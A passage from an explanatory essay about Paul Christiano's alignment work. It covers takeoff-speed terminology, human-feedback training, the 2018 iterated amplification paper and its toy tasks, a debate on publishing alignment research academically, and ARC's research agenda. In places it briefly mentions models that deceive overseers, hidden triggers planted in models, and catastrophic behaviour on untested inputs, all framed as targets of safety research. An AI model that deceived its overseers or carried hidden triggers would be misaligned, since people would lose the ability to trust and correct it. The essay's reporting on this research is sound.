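|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in the fifth year. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI goes from about 1% of world output to 75% in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, world output would grow by only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast.

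Christiano had tried to prevent the misunderstanding by writing that a slower takeoff means faster progress. He expected AI to speed up the economy a lot before it became incredibly powerful, so the world would already be changing quickly by then. In a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI's large effects are further away.

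Raemon (2024), who works on LessWrong, had a nearly opposite complaint in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more time, but now thought a smooth takeoff might well arrive sooner than a sudden one, because AI would be helping to develop better AI throughout. Christiano happened to expect takeoff to be both smooth and fairly distant, which made the two ideas easy to confuse. Raemon thought the confusion had wasted a lot of time on LessWrong and would mislead policymakers, so he proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

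The old terms are still in use anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses "slow takeoff" in 2026 and explains that this would be "still extremely rapid by historical standards". It also gives an older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries.

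## From blog posts to papers, and the case for academic publishing

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff spread from a blog post without an academic paper behind it. He named two candidates for his proudest work, both on training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread mainly through conference papers, while the theory of iterated amplification spread mainly through blog posts.

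Christiano knew how to write for conferences. In *Publications*, he lists a best paper award from 2011 and best student paper awards from 2014 and 2016, all at conferences on theoretical computer science or learning theory. The 2014 award came in the same year as "Approval-directed agents".

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", by Christiano and five co-authors, appeared in 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In their method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict which clips they prefer, and the agent trains on those predictions. One agent learned to do a backflip this way. *Paul F. Christiano*, dblp's index of his academic work up to March 2025, then lists a preprint on language models in 2019, a conference paper on summarising text in 2020 and another on following instructions in 2022.

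Besides the papers, Christiano also took credit for getting people at OpenAI excited about the method. In 2021 he imagined a sudden jump in computing power that made the largest labs' models dangerous. He thought the labs would in that case want to use something like human feedback, and that their staff's existing knowledge of it would help. He expected the discussion of debate and iterated amplification to have a moderate positive effect.

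### What the 2018 paper tested

The main academic paper on iterated amplification came out in October 2018, almost four years after the first post on approval-directed agents and a few weeks before the forum sequence began. The paper seems never to have been peer reviewed. The database dblp lists it only as a preprint, and Christiano's own list gives no conference, although neither would show a rejected submission.

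*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used five toy problems with known answers. A short program, H, stood in for the human. It could split each problem into easier ones but didn't solve the whole problem.

| Task | What the model has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones | 6,000 |
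| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of one shuffle | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to the group containing a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

Four processes ran at the same time:

1. H split a question into parts, the current model X answered them, and H combined the answers. The system recorded each decision H made.
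2. A second model, H′, learned to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ took H's place and worked with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learned to give those answers directly, without splitting the questions.

Suppose H needs to find where an item goes after 40 repeats of a shuffle. H asks X where it goes after 20, then where an item in that new position goes after another 20. If X can already answer for 20 repeats, these two sub-questions are enough. Without X, H would have to keep splitting the question until it had looked up 40 single moves. Once X has learned to answer for 40 repeats in one step, it can help with 80.

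The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown, even though X never trained on the correct answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, while H had to step in at most 24,000 times, at least 400 times fewer. The first figure counts correct answers, while the second counts decisions about how to split a question. But part of the researchers' argument was that a model can learn to split a problem from far fewer examples than it needs to learn the whole task.

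The method used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer took three to ten calls to each model, and X trained on the answer only about ten times before the system discarded it. In his March 2017 post, Christiano had hoped that calls to the overseer would add just 10%. The increase in the 2018 experiments was much larger, though they didn't aim for that figure.

The paper also includes a small measurement of how errors build up. If X is right 95% of the time and H needs two answers from it, both will be right only about 90% of the time, assuming independent errors. In the shuffling task, the group's accuracy at each level was slightly below X's accuracy one level down. Christiano had proposed reliability amplification to solve this problem. H could return a question mark when the answers it received conflicted, but the paper does not test reliability amplification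 separately.

The experiments supported one claim from the posts, that a model can keep improving by learning from a team that includes copies of itself, with no outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues were clear that they had not shown whether people can split up interesting real problems, and they relied on argument for that. They wrote that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. They also argued that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies trained only to answer questions wouldn't have.

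The experiments didn't test whether the process keeps a model aligned, which was the main purpose of the posts. A shortest-path problem gives a model no incentive to deceive anyone. X also learned only by copying the team's answers, without the rewards and inspections that Zhu had described as the main safeguards. The paper therefore tested the part of the scheme that mattered least for safety, probably because it was the easiest to measure.

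OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, is about as tentative as one of Christiano's posts. OpenAI said it was presenting the idea in its "preliminary state" and planned to use real people later. Christiano and others involved people in the work for a 2021 preprint on summarising books, in which a model summarises short passages and then summarises the summaries.

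### A co-author who struggled with the agenda

In November 2018, Jan Leike and others at DeepMind released *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which proposed using human feedback recursively. For example, one agent suggests a plan, a second agent points out the plan's biggest weakness, and a person uses that criticism to judge the plan. The discussion under *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) contains the clearest criticism of Christiano by name on this subject.

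Wei Dai asked whether the proposal was part of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had described something very similar in an earlier post. Leike wasn't entirely sure. He said other people "seem to struggle" to understand the agenda too, and that he and his colleagues had thought amplification was something quite different when they developed their own idea. Debate, AlphaGo and recursive reward modelling all looked to him like instances of amplification, and it wasn't obvious to him what wouldn't count as one.

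Leike had written the 2017 paper with Christiano, and Christiano had given him comments on the new one. If he found the agenda hard to pin down, a machine learning academic with no connection to Christiano would probably have found it harder. Leike said the clearest explanations he had found were Cotra's short summary and Christiano's latest paper, so the paper helped at least one well-informed reader.

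Christiano told Leike that recursive reward modelling fitted his framework, though debate didn't. As he understood it, the DeepMind team had arrived at recursive reward modelling mostly independently. He had introduced iterated amplification as "an analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise", and said he hadn't done the work that would justify planting a flag. He now thought it had probably been naive to expect to keep the two apart without being much more careful, and he hoped he hadn't made it too much harder for others to get credit. In 2021 he would describe the same problem as a hypothetical.

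Wei Dai wondered if the DeepMind team had missed the earlier post. They had certainly read some of Christiano's work, because *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites "Christiano, 2017" among earlier attempts to define the problem. That citation is almost certainly to a blog post, since his only sole-authored academic work that year was his thesis on online learning.

### Krueger's argument and the replies

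David Krueger, an academic and one of Leike's co-authors, later made a general case for writing alignment research up properly and submitting it to machine learning conferences. He said alignment researchers outside universities had told him that publishing was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger answered that they couldn't know who else might contribute, and that more machine learning researchers were taking the risks seriously as AI improved. They then said they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should make their money conditional on legible work.

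He also suggested, cynically by his own description, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to talk to them and nobody more skilled makes their work obsolete. A commenter objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Christiano's posts were free, but Zhu and Nguyen both needed his corrections to get his views right. There is no sign that he wanted readers to rely on his corrections.

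The main reply was that publishing would reduce how much research people did. One researcher thought that, for some people and projects, getting into a conference would cut their research by half or more, especially if it changed what they chose to work on. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment and instead emailed neuroscientists whose work he discussed. He was confident that this had reached far more of them than papers would have. Another commenter thought authors were wrong to compare only their own losses and gains from publishing, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

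The 2018 paper gives both of them some support. It used problems with known answers so that experiments would need few resources and be easy to evaluate, but this left out most of what the posts were about. However, it gave Leike something definite to compare his own proposal with.

Several people recommended preprints as a compromise, since a preprint is easy to cite and takes much less time than peer review. However, moderators at the main preprint server had rejected some hurried conversions of posts, and a commenter who had turned two forum projects into preprints said both needed substantial rewriting, which he thought was worthwhile. Preprints also bring less feedback than peer review. Christiano released the 2018 paper as a preprint, which seems a reasonable choice for an idea at that stage.

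Others pointed out that a lot of good technical work is unreadable to outsiders. One argued that climate modellers should spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon, and that people who care enough will learn it. This is true, but academics in neighbouring fields had trouble too. A machine learning researcher who agreed with Krueger often found research on LessWrong even harder to follow than academic papers. Another commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they couldn't judge whether the work was wrong because it had too little connection to code or mathematics.

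Hardly anyone seems to have criticised Christiano by name for keeping his ideas out of journals. Krueger divided the field into academics, industry labs that build large models, and everyone else, and criticised the third group. Christiano was at OpenAI when the 2018 paper came out, so he belonged to the second group until he founded ARC. One commenter blamed Yudkowsky for the habit of avoiding academia. In *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, Waschke-Wischedag (2023) warned forum writers in general that most researchers would never notice work that appeared only on a few websites. Critics who named Christiano, such as Leike, mostly complained that he was hard to understand.

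An academic format doesn't guarantee an audience either. In 2018 Christiano co-wrote a preprint about a contest to build models that can withstand inputs designed to fool them. Three years later he wished more people had taken up the contest, and thought most had been too intimidated to try seriously. He suspected that the problem needed large, dull investments, such as labelling a lot of data, which academics could reasonably decline to make.

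### How ARC publishes

Christiano's first major report at ARC combined the two routes. "Eliciting latent knowledge" (2021), which he wrote with Cotra and Mark Xu, is about getting an AI to reveal what it knows when its overseers can't trust what they see, for instance because someone has hacked the cameras. ARC released it as a Google document, and Christiano includes it in his list of publications, though it isn't in dblp. ARC also offered prizes for proposed solutions, which gave outsiders a reason to work through a long and unusual document. Christiano's 2018 prize for criticism of iterated amplification had done the same.

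ARC then turned to preprints. "Formalizing the presumption of independence" (2022) and a 2024 paper deal with heuristic estimators, methods for estimating well without a proof, often by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. A third paper, on detecting hidden triggers in models, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025.

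An example from ARC shows how such an estimate differs from ordinary sampling. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average score, suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, for a total of 40. Sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the other numbers resemble the ones we checked. A heuristic estimator can instead start by assuming that the scores are unrelated and balance out. The numbers we haven't checked then contribute zero, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

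ARC wants to use much the same approach to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, working from the model's internal structure. A model that behaves well in every test might still do something catastrophic on an input the testers never tried, so ARC doesn't want to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour.

By 2026 some of this research was defined clearly enough for ARC to divide among researchers. ARC was looking for estimators that at least match sampling, on average, for each kind of computation. ARC's account describes this as ideal work for academics in different fields, though that was its writer's personal view. One academic could extend ARC's results on simple neural networks to transformers, another could work on Turing machines, and a third could take a problem from condensed matter physics.

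Other parts were harder to hand over. Estimating a model's behaviour on real data, such as the questions people send to a chatbot, had become bounded technical problems, but they still required too much background. The author hoped that with some more work, ARC could break off pieces for academics. Nobody had yet stated a precise conjecture for a third idea, detecting when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons. This fits Gooen's distinction between exploration and academic writing quite well. A journal could hardly review the third idea yet, but ARC can describe it in a post and say that it is stuck.

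ARC has also recommended three posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, to anyone who wants to understand the objections to its plans. The posts discuss ARC's overall vision and the obstacles it faces. An anonymous referee would have been more independent than a former employee, but would probably have known much less about the agenda, and outsiders would not normally have seen the referee's report. Like posts on Christiano's blog, Matolcsi's have become outdated. According to the 2026 account, they and ARC's own previous overview lack much of what ARC now considers central, because the work has moved on since they came out.

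### Later papers on supervising stronger models

Recent research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, a question very close to the title of the 2018 paper. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines several weak models, one word fragment at a time, to produce better training data for a strong one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about choosing weak supervisors by what the stronger model learns from them. Both cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an earlier OpenAI paper that started this line of work.

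That OpenAI paper in turn cites Christiano's 2017 conference paper as an example of research in which people supervise today's models without facing the main difficulties of supervising superhuman ones. The description is fair, and Christiano had been writing about those difficulties on his blog. Three papers from one narrow area are too small a sample to settle whether his posts or his papers have had more influence, but they show one way his work reaches newer research, indirectly and through his peer-reviewed paper.
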